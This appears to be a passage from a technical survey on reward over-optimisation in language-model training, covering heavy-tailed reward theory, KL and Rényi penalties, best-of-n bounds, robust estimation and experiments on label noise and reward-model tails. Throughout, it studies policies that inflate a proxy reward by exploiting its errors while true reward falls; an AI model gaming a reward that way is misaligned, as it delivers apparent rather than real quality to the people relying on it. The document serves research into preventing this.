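The term χ² − g² appears because the part of the policy's movement that raised the proxy cannot also lower the true reward through the remainder. In the example, the guaranteed gain increases to 0.77. Both bounds become positive when g exceeds √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), so they certify the same policies as improvements.

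Neither theorem shows that such a policy exists. The analyst must also know ρ, which depends on second moments and is hard to estimate when a few extreme responses dominate those moments. For tasks with many steps, the divergence must compare how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. *Correlated Proxies* proves that penalties on the choice of action in each state generally cannot give this kind of guarantee, because small changes in behaviour can accumulate and lead to very different states.

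### Rényi divergence and sub-Weibull rewards

By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy-Schwarz, a bound on the Rényi divergence of order α controls any error with a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). At α = 3, the error needs a finite moment of order 1.5, which the t⁻² tail has. The required order goes to infinity as α approaches 1, where the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. A bound on the KL divergence can fail to control even an error with finite moments of every order.

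Zhang and colleagues study rewards with sub-Weibull tails, which have finite moments of every order. In their first example, a selector picks one of n values. If the values are sub-Gaussian with mean zero and variance proxy σ², the average selected value is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information, a KL divergence that measures how strongly the choice depends on the values. They use the modified best-of-n selector described earlier to show that no such bound holds for heavier tails. As n grows, the selector's I stays bounded but the average selected value does not. The order-2 Rényi version of the information is 8.6 for a million values and keeps growing with n, so it reflects the rare choices that barely affect the KL version.

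Their Lemma 5.1 describes the policy that maximises the average reward under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only the very best responses, the policy multiplies the reference probability of y by a factor proportional to

max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where t is a threshold that the limit determines. With order 2, a response 100 above the threshold gets ten times the factor of a response 10 above it. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the ratio between their factors would be e⁹⁰. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with limiting the influence of extreme rewards, but the truncation removes only the responses below t. The extreme rewards have less influence because the factor grows as a power of the reward instead of exponentially.

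Theorem 5.2 then limits how far the average reward can rise. Let C be the smallest number for which exp((|r − mean|/C)^θ) averages at most 2 under the reference policy. For every policy,

rise in average reward ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where c depends on α and θ. The proof starts from an inequality for non-negative numbers x and y:

xy ≤ 2^(1/θ) · x · (log(x + A))^(1/θ) + exp(y^θ)

Here A is a sufficiently large constant. The proof sets x to the probability ratio and y to the reward's distance from its mean divided by C, then averages both sides over the reference policy. The left side becomes the average distance under the new policy. The final term is at most 2 by the definition of C, and Jensen's inequality bounds the middle term by the Rényi divergence. The proof does not use the reward's moment generating function, so the theorem covers θ below 1.

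### How tight the sub-Weibull bound is

At zero divergence the two policies are identical, so the reward cannot rise, but the bound is still positive. For θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the proof requires A to be at least 9,216, which makes c about 9.1 and the bound at zero divergence 335C. A sharper calculation of A would reduce this to about 128C, but this method always gives a positive bound at zero divergence.

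The next table uses a reward with the tail exp(−√t), for which C is about 4.9 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The second column follows from the formula in Lemma 5.1.

| Rényi divergence of order 2 | Largest possible rise | Finite-variance bound | Theorem 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,650 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2,040 |
| 5 | 40 | 54 | 3,950 |
| 10 | 128 | 664 | 7,240 |
| 20 | 454 | 98,500 | 16,800 |

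The finite-variance bound is exact for small divergences but grows exponentially. Theorem 5.2 gives a smaller bound only above a divergence of about 16. Its bound grows at the correct rate, since the largest possible rise also increases roughly with the square of the divergence when θ = 1/2. The theorem is therefore useful for showing that the rise is finite and how it scales, but the simpler finite-variance bound is better at the small divergences where a developer would want a guarantee.

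Applied to the proxy reward, the theorem rules out unlimited inflation of the proxy at a fixed divergence, which Zhang and colleagues describe as preventing catastrophic Goodhart in the reward model. It does not guarantee that the true reward rises or even stays the same, because it still allows a policy to gain a modest amount of proxy reward entirely from errors in the proxy.

The proof bounds changes in both directions, so, like the sub-Gaussian bound, it also applies to the true reward or the reward error if that quantity is sub-Weibull. But if the error had the distribution in the table, Theorem 5.2 could not guarantee any improvement until the proxy had risen by more than 1,650. The finite-variance bound guarantees an improvement at a divergence of 1 once the proxy has risen by more than 5.9.

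### Best-of-n sampling

Theorem 5.3 applies the same method to best-of-n sampling. Suppose rewards have a continuous distribution, and replace each response's reward by its rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. For a single response this fraction is uniform. For the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1). Integrating the α-th power of this density gives the bound

D_α ≤ (1/(α − 1)) · log(n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1))

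which is never more than log n. Substituting it into Theorem 5.2 gives the (log n)^(1/θ) limit on reward growth mentioned earlier.

The constants are again large. For the tail exp(−√t) and a million samples, Theorem 5.3 bounds the rise at about 9,800, if C refers to the reward after subtracting its mean, as the proof requires. A maximal inequality in the same paper bounds the average best reward at 764, and the actual average is about 209.

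Assuming only finite variance gives a weaker bound, but it also covers power laws with finite variance. For order 2, the formula implies that χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so the rise is at most the standard deviation times (n − 1)/√(2n − 1). This bound grows like √n instead of a power of log n. For the t⁻³ tail with n = 1,000, the bound is 19 and the actual rise is 12. Sub-Weibull theorems don't apply to this tail, because a power law is heavier than exp(−t^θ) for every positive θ.

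### Numerical rewards with a finite moment of order 1 + ε

A learner that observes numerical rewards can learn even when the noise has infinite variance. The standard assumption in that case is that the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + ε for some ε between 0 and 1. The learner then has to replace the ordinary average, which a single very large observation can distort.

Truncation sets an observation to zero if it is too large. In the version that Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe, the limit for the t-th observation is

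(u·t / log(1/δ))^(1/(1 + ε))

where u is a known bound on the average of |X|^(1+ε). The limit increases with t, so the bias from discarded observations shrinks as data accumulate. With the fixed reward clipping common in deep reinforcement learning, the bias never goes away. Zhuang and Sui view their truncation as an adaptive form of clipping.

Median-of-means divides the observations into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Suppose the variance is 1 and there are 56 blocks of 100 observations. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average is within 0.2 of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half the block averages are. Whether each average is within 0.2 is a bounded yes-or-no outcome, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and gives a probability of at most 0.0009 that half or more are further away. The method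 therefore needs 5,600 observations for 99.9% confidence, while Chebyshev's inequality applied to the ordinary average needs 25,000.

Both estimators have an error of order

(log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1 + ε))

which for ε = 1 is the same rate as for bounded observations. This determines the regret in a bandit problem. To detect a difference of g between two options, the learner needs about g^(−(1+ε)/ε) observations. The hardest difference over T rounds is therefore about T^(−ε/(1+ε)), and a learner that cannot detect it has regret of order T^(1/(1+ε)). The last column of the table divides this by T and leaves out constants.

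| Finite moment | Extra data needed to halve the error | Regret | Average regret per round after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 (ε = 1) | 4 times | T^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Order 1.5 (ε = 1/2) | 8 times | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Order 1.25 (ε = 1/4) | 32 times | T^(4/5) | 0.06 |

*Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) proved that when the differences between the options' mean rewards are fixed, finite variance is enough for regret over T rounds to grow in proportion to log T, and that no stricter tail condition improves this order. Its algorithm, Robust UCB, requires a known bound on the moment. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) removes that requirement when the noise is symmetric, but its regret bound is larger by a logarithmic factor. *Fast UCB-type algorithms for stochastic bandits* (2024) also uses symmetry, and its algorithms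 are intended to reduce the heavy computation that Robust UCB with truncation needs.

Zhuang and Sui extended these methods from bandits to environments in which actions change the state. Their algorithm, Heavy-UCRL2, keeps a set of environments that are consistent with the data, using a robust estimate for each reward, and follows the best policy for the most favourable environment in the set. With S states, A actions and an average of at most D steps to get from any state to any other, its regret is of order

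DS√(AT) + (SAT)^(1/(1+ε))

up to logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning how the environment responds to actions, which is usually the harder problem. For ε below 1, the cost of learning rewards eventually becomes larger. With 10 states, 4 actions, D = 10 and ε = 1/2, this happens after about 25 million steps, ignoring constants. The ordinary average would not work in this algorithm. Its valid confidence interval contains a power of 1/δ, and the proof needs δ to shrink as time passes, so the interval never becomes narrow enough to be useful.

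Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, treat rewards that are linear in d known features. Their bandit algorithm, HEAVY-OFUL, fits the weights with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so that no single observation can dominate the fit. The regret over T rounds is of order

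d · T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) · √(1 + the sum of ν_t²)

where ν_t measures the size of the noise in round t. For constant noise this equals d·T^(1/(1+ε)), which is optimal in the worst case. When there is little noise, the regret is much smaller. Truncation does not have this advantage because its limit depends on the raw size of the rewards. A reward that is always exactly 5 has no noise, but its moments are still large. For ε = 1, Jiayi Huang and colleagues obtain the same order of regret as for bounded rewards, both in bandits and in tasks with several steps.

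More recent work has extended robust estimation to evaluating a policy from data recorded under another policy. Zhang and colleagues cite the log-sum-exponential estimator, a 2025 method by Behnamnia and colleagues. It averages exp(λX) over the observations X, takes the logarithm and divides by λ. If λ is negative, a huge observation adds almost nothing to the average of the exponentials. With λ = −0.1, nine rewards of 1 and one of 1,000 give an estimate of about 2, while their ordinary average is 100.9.

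All the regret theorems above still require the mean reward to be bounded. Jiayi Huang and colleagues, for example, assume known bounds on the features and weights. Only the noise around each mean is heavy-tailed, and the learner can average it away by trying the same or similar options again.

### Why robust estimation does not carry over to comparisons

Preference labels are already bounded by 1, so truncating them at any limit of 1 or more changes nothing, and median-of-means cannot improve on the rate that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees for their ordinary average. Robust estimators remove the influence of extreme observations, but comparison data contain none. The extreme values are in the true reward and the reward error, which nobody observes. If one response has a reward of 1,000 and the other has a reward of 0, the label is 1, and it would almost certainly still be 1 if the higher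 reward were only 20.

A heavy-tailed true reward could greatly increase the number of labels needed. Suppose the true reward has the t⁻³ tail, and an analyst ignores the part of each reward above a cap of M. For policies with a chi-squared divergence of at most 3, the ignored part averages at most √(4/M), by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Holding this bound to 0.5 requires a cap of 16. Comparing a response at the cap with a typical one then involves a gap of about 14.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, measuring that gap to within 1 takes on the order of e^14.5, or two million, labels. If the true reward were standard normal, a cap of 1.1 would be enough, and the corresponding factor would be about 3. Some methods may need fewer labels, since an online algorithm can compare good responses with each other. Still, assuming only finite variance, which adds little to the sample complexity with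 numerical rewards, may add a great deal with comparisons.

No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine comparison labels with a heavy-tailed true reward or reward error. Zhang and colleagues allow heavy tails but take the reward function as given, so the number of labels does not appear in their theorems. Audrey Huang and colleagues start from labels but assume a finite reward range, as do Mingyu Chen and colleagues. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that a greedy online method's total regret can stay bounded as the number of rounds grows, but its conditions also imply a uniform bound on the rewards.

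## Experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and measurements of real tails

The theorems on heavy-tailed rewards prove that bad policies exist under a KL penalty. They do not establish whether training finds those policies, or whether the errors of real reward models have heavy tails. Researchers have studied the first question by training on rewards with artificially heavy tails, and the second by sampling scores from reward models. Other experiments deliberately reverse preference labels to test methods designed for noisy data.

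### Training on rewards with artificial tails

Zhang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on rewards whose tails they controlled. The proxy reward came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model they had fitted to HH-RLHF. A stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored the results but was not used in training. They call its scores the gold reward.

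They rescaled the proxy reward r to a common mean and spread, then replaced it with

sign(r) · |r|^κ

for κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10. This keeps the order of the responses but makes the tail much heavier. If r is sub-Gaussian, the new reward is sub-Weibull with index 2/κ, which is 1/4 at κ = 8. At that power a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. For each κ, they compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, always with a weight of 1. Runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, with an evaluation on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps.

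With the KL penalty and the higher powers, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With the Rényi penalties, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in an adversarial test, where the heavy tail came from weaknesses in the reward model.

The results favour the Rényi penalty, as the theory predicts. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward fell as the divergence grew. This is the more familiar pattern of over-optimisation, and it differs from the failure that Kwa and colleagues proved possible, in which the policy stays close to the reference policy and the true reward hardly changes.

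The fixed weight also makes the comparison hard to interpret. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so a weight of 1 is a stricter penalty at order 10 than at order 1. The gold reward may have levelled off under the Rényi penalties partly because the policy stopped changing. Tuning the weight of each penalty to reach the same final KL divergence would test this. The evaluations also estimated the Rényi divergence from only 16 prompts, even though rare, large probability ratios can dominate it.

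Raising rewards to a power changes both their tail and how responses to the same prompt compare. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores four responses to each prompt. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so no normalised reward can exceed 1.73, however extreme the original. If the runs included this step, the size of an extreme reward could not have driven any single update. After the power transformation, the response whose original reward is furthest from zero dominates the group, and the update carries little information about the order of the other three.

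The extreme rewards also came from scores that were fairly ordinary before the transformation. To confirm that the tails were heavy, Zhang and colleagues estimated the moment generating function by averaging exp(s × reward) over sampled responses. At s = −0.4 and κ = 8, the average in the KL run was about 5.8 million, compared with 1.8 for the original rewards. The slope of the average's logarithm with respect to s implies that rewards near −47.5 dominate the average. An original score of about −1.6 is enough to produce such a reward.

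In a second set of runs, they added heavy-tailed noise with mean zero to the reward. Training was again stable under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, but the results include no KL run, so they do not show that a KL penalty would have failed. Unlike reward error, this noise gives a policy nothing to exploit if it is drawn afresh each time, because it does not raise the average reward of any response.

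As in the SE-POPO experiments, a model replaced human judges. A fall in the gold reward therefore shows that the scores of two reward models diverged, and human judgments might have differed from both. Because the heavy tails were artificial, the runs also provide no evidence about how often such tails occur in practice, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

### Flips that depend on the trajectories

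Most simulations of label noise reverse every label with the same probability. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares this uniform noise with eight patterns in which the reversals depend on the pair of trajectories being compared. A scripted judge always preferred the simulated robot trajectory with the higher true return, and the researchers then reversed 10% to 40% of the labels. The learner was RIME, a method that corrects labels that conflict with its current reward model.

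The table gives the final return, averaged over five runs, when 30% of labels were wrong. The number after ± is the standard deviation.

| Labels reversed | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 363 ± 177 | 473 ± 83 | 313 ± 194 |
| Pairs with similar trajectories | 517 ± 228 | 381 ± 106 | 214 ± 135 |
| Pairs with similar predicted returns | 498 ± 130 | 182 ± 114 | 195 ± 118 |
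| Pairs where RIME is least likely to notice | 550 ± 157 | 408 ± 139 | 85 ± 34 |

Uniform noise matches the theory of random flips. The scripted judge makes no mistakes of its own, so the noise makes each label wrong with probability 0.3, which satisfies the Massart condition. The third pattern reverses the label on every pair whose predicted returns differ by less than a threshold. Its flip rate is 1 on those pairs and 0 elsewhere, so the relevant proofs are those about flip rates above one half. The last pattern resembles adversarial corruption of a fixed fraction of the labels.

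The patterned noise usually did more harm than uniform noise. Across the eight patterns and three robots, it gave a lower return in 20 of 24 comparisons at 10% noise, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Many of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. The large loss on HalfCheetah when pairs had similar predicted returns is one of the clearer effects.

These patterns also produce more wrong labels than ordinary confusion would. A person who cannot tell two trajectories apart would choose the worse one about half the time, but the simulated judge always chooses it. Reversing the label on a nearly tied pair does less damage if the true returns are also close, which may be why the Walker robot still learned fairly well when similar trajectories were mislabeled.

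Li, Kethireddy and Das also compared RIME with three methods that do not try to detect wrong labels. RIME did not come first in 94% of settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so by that standard RIME did badly only on HalfCheetah. Li, Kethireddy and Das nevertheless take the results as evidence that noise detection does not generalise to patterned noise.

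### A robust loss on clean and noisy labels

A method can also allow for wrong labels without trying to find them. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose DPO-PRO, which trains on a pessimistic version of each preference probability. Suppose the data give response A a probability q of beating response B. If the model already favours A, DPO-PRO replaces q with

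q − √(ρ·q(1 − q))

and if the model favours B, it adds the square root instead. A larger ρ makes the method more cautious.

They trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on prompts and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model supplied the preference probabilities, which they mixed with the opposite preferences at a rate of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The comparison included ordinary DPO and DrDPO, an earlier method that guards against changes in the whole data distribution. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's response beat the dataset's preferred response, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini.

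| Method | No flips | Flip rate 0.3 | Flip rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| DrDPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |

In the paper's results, DPO and DrDPO both outperform DPO-PRO on the reward-model measures at a flip rate of 0.3, although the text reports that DPO-PRO does better than both at every noise level. With clean labels, the cautious version of DPO-PRO does worse than ordinary DPO by either judge.

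The formula suggests that this happens because the method in effect treats some pairs as ties. At ρ = 0.1, the loss for any pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65 is lowest when the model keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for the two responses. At a flip rate of 0.3, this range includes every pair on which the better response would win up to 88% of clean comparisons.

At a flip rate of 0.6, q always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the cautious version treats every pair as a tie, while ordinary DPO learns the reversed preferences. DPO-PRO's advantage in the last column therefore probably comes from learning very little. This is sensible when most labels are wrong, but it does not recover people's preferences. The result is consistent with the proofs that no correction can succeed without a way to know that the flip rate exceeds one half.

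In a second task, language models wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' calls. On clean labels, the win rates were 55.0% for DPO, 40.0% for DrDPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. At a flip rate of 0.3, they were 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9%, in the same order. DPO-PRO again did much worse than DPO on clean data. But no theory of label noise predicts that reversing 30% of the preferences should raise DPO-PRO's win rate by almost 29 points, so something other than robustness, such as variation between runs, probably affected these results.

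### The first measurements of reward-model tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a developer would optimise.

The researchers used two diagnostics. A quantile plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a chosen distribution, and a straight line indicates a good match. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest scores to a threshold. If the tail falls like t^(−a), the estimate settles near 1/a as the threshold changes.

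The OpenAssistant model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for the generated texts did too, apart from a longer lower tail, but their Hill estimate did not stabilize. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, one outlier was compatible with a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at high thresholds but fluctuated at lower ones. A true value of 0.20 would mean that the tail decays like t⁻⁵. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the generated texts because nobody uses a random-token generator as a reference policy.

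They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. Llama would almost never produce the highest-scoring one they found. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 from Llama, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They found no sign of the enormous rewards at a small KL divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

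Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, and took this as strong evidence that the reward errors were light-tailed too. They acknowledged that heavy tails in the true reward and the error could cancel out, but considered this unusual. It may be less unusual for very bad responses. As with clipped rewards, a disastrous response with an ordinary score has a large error, so the scores can be light-tailed even when the errors are heavy-tailed. Detecting this requires some measure of the true reward.

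### Why samples reveal little about extreme scores

A sample of 16,000 texts has a 98.4% chance of containing no event that happens once in a million texts. Scores that follow a normal distribution except once in a million texts would therefore almost always pass the same checks as normal ones. In the earlier example with the t⁻² tail, a policy could raise the average error by almost 20 using only errors that rare.

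Larger samples extend the observed range of scores only slowly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses best-of-N selection with normal scores and finds that the highest of N scores grows like √(2 log N) standard deviations. This is about 4.3 for 10,000 samples and about 5.3 for a million, so taking a hundred times as many samples adds only about one standard deviation.

Estimates of the tail's shape are also unstable, as Zhou (2026) shows in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* using toxicity scores for text from language models. The usual method fits a curve to the scores above a high threshold and estimates a tail index ξ. A positive ξ means a power-law tail like t^(−1/ξ), and a negative ξ means the scores have a hard upper limit.

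In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the inputs of a language model appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had used only the top 5% of scores, or 100 per condition, so the difference had a standard error of about 0.27, roughly the size of the apparent effect. The fitted curves had nonetheless passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 31,400 prompts per condition when ξ is near zero.

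The same outputs can also look heavy-tailed or light-tailed depending on the scale of the score. The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, and the fits gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which implies an extremely heavy tail that a variable bounded above by 1 cannot have. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and used a higher threshold, the estimates lay between −0.18 and 0. For a policy guarantee, the relevant scale is that of the reward the optimiser maximises.

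The theorems on KL penalties depend on whether the tail is heavier than exponential, and even a perfect estimate of ξ = 0 would not determine this. The index only separates power laws from lighter tails. Normal and exponential tails have ξ = 0, but so do the log-normal distribution and the tail exp(−√t), both of which are heavier than exponential.

### Newer models and answers that can be checked

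Later measurements also found tails that looked normal. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) had a small Llama model complete partial solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For each of two partial solutions, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 5,000 completions. On quantile plots, a normal curve fitted to the top 20% of scores had R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 for one fitted to all the scores. Nine more partial solutions gave similar results.

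These values mostly describe the bulk of the top 1,000 scores, since a few extreme points have little effect on R². The fit therefore does not justify extrapolating to events that occur once in a million samples. The study ran this check on one small model and one set of problems. It also treated the reward model as the true objective, so it provides no information about reward error.

Part of a reward model's error can be observed on problems with verifiable answers. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score an existing dataset of responses to mathematics, formal proof and programming problems. The dataset had 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often had a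 larger variance.

That is enough to make best-of-n selection fail with light tails. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect responses are both normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If the correct responses have the higher mean and the smaller standard deviation, the two groups' highest scores become roughly equal when n is

exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Beyond this point, the highest-scoring response is increasingly likely to be incorrect. If correct responses score 1 higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct responses and 1.3 for incorrect ones, the crossover comes at about n = 260 samples. If the standard deviation for incorrect responses is 1.5, it comes at about 7, and if it is 1.1, at about 5 × 10²¹. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether accuracy rises over any practical range of n or starts falling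 almost at once.

When the spreads are equal, the outcome is better but improves slowly with N. In the normal model from *Whether or Where?*, the shortfall from a perfect true reward goes to zero roughly like exp(−√(2 log N)/σ), where σ is the common standard deviation.

Yano and colleagues confirmed the predicted rise and fall in accuracy on synthetic normal scores and found some real settings in which accuracy did not rise steadily. They also tested a rule that fits two normal distributions to the scores and stops sampling near the estimated crossover. The rule does not need to know which answers are correct. With the reward model that showed over-optimisation most often, it improved accuracy on the affected problems and used fewer samples. It did not help where accuracy was rising steadily.

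These measurements address the independence assumption in the theorem on light-tailed errors. If a correct answer has a true reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, a larger variance among incorrect answers means the error depends on the true reward. This supports Kwa and colleagues' explanation for over-optimisation in earlier experiments, but does not rule out heavy tails as another cause. Yano and colleagues found that extreme-value distributions fit the real scores reasonably well, but that family includes distributions with bounded, light and heavy tails.

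### Disagreement between judges

The assumptions about labels need a different kind of measurement. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that the annotators who supplied their training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. An agreement rate of this kind is compatible with very different models of the labels:

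| Possible explanation of 73% agreement | Consequence for the theorems |
|---|---|
| Every pair has a reward gap of 1.65 under Bradley-Terry | The reward range could be small |
| Everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest | Some gaps could be arbitrarily large |
| One response is always better, but 16% of labels are flipped | The labels have the wrong mean |

Repeated labels on the same pairs could separate some of these explanations, though they cannot reveal an error that all annotators share. If annotators repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, stable differences in taste explain the disagreement better than utility noise drawn anew for each label, and one annotator's labels are probably not independent.

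Unanimous answers, like the 100 straight wins in the earlier example, set no upper limit on a reward gap, so even thousands of pairs with unanimous answers could not confirm an assumed reward range.

The same problem affects automated judges. For the health-worker task, Kim and colleagues asked a language model to judge each pair ten times and used the answers to estimate its uncertainty. If all ten agree, the estimated probability is 0 or 1, and DPO-PRO's correction disappears. The repetitions measure the model's consistency, not whether its preferences match people's.

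Li, Kethireddy and Das measured the errors of automated judges on simulated tasks with a known true reward. They had three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL compare images from CartPole, where the learner balances a pole, and from a robot soccer task. The error rates for the 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter models were 45.8%, 7.0% and 0.8% on CartPole, and 46.3%, 35.6% and 29.6% on soccer.

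The errors were often on pairs of similar images. A Bradley-Terry model would also produce errors on near ties, so a high error rate alone does not mean that the labels have the wrong mean. On CartPole, a policy trained on the smallest model's labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained on labels flipped uniformly at random at the same rate. The two larger models' labels gave worse returns than uniform flips at the matching rates, though these returns came from single runs. On soccer, the goal sometimes almost hid the ball, and a judge that overlooks the ball can make the same mistake on every similar pair.
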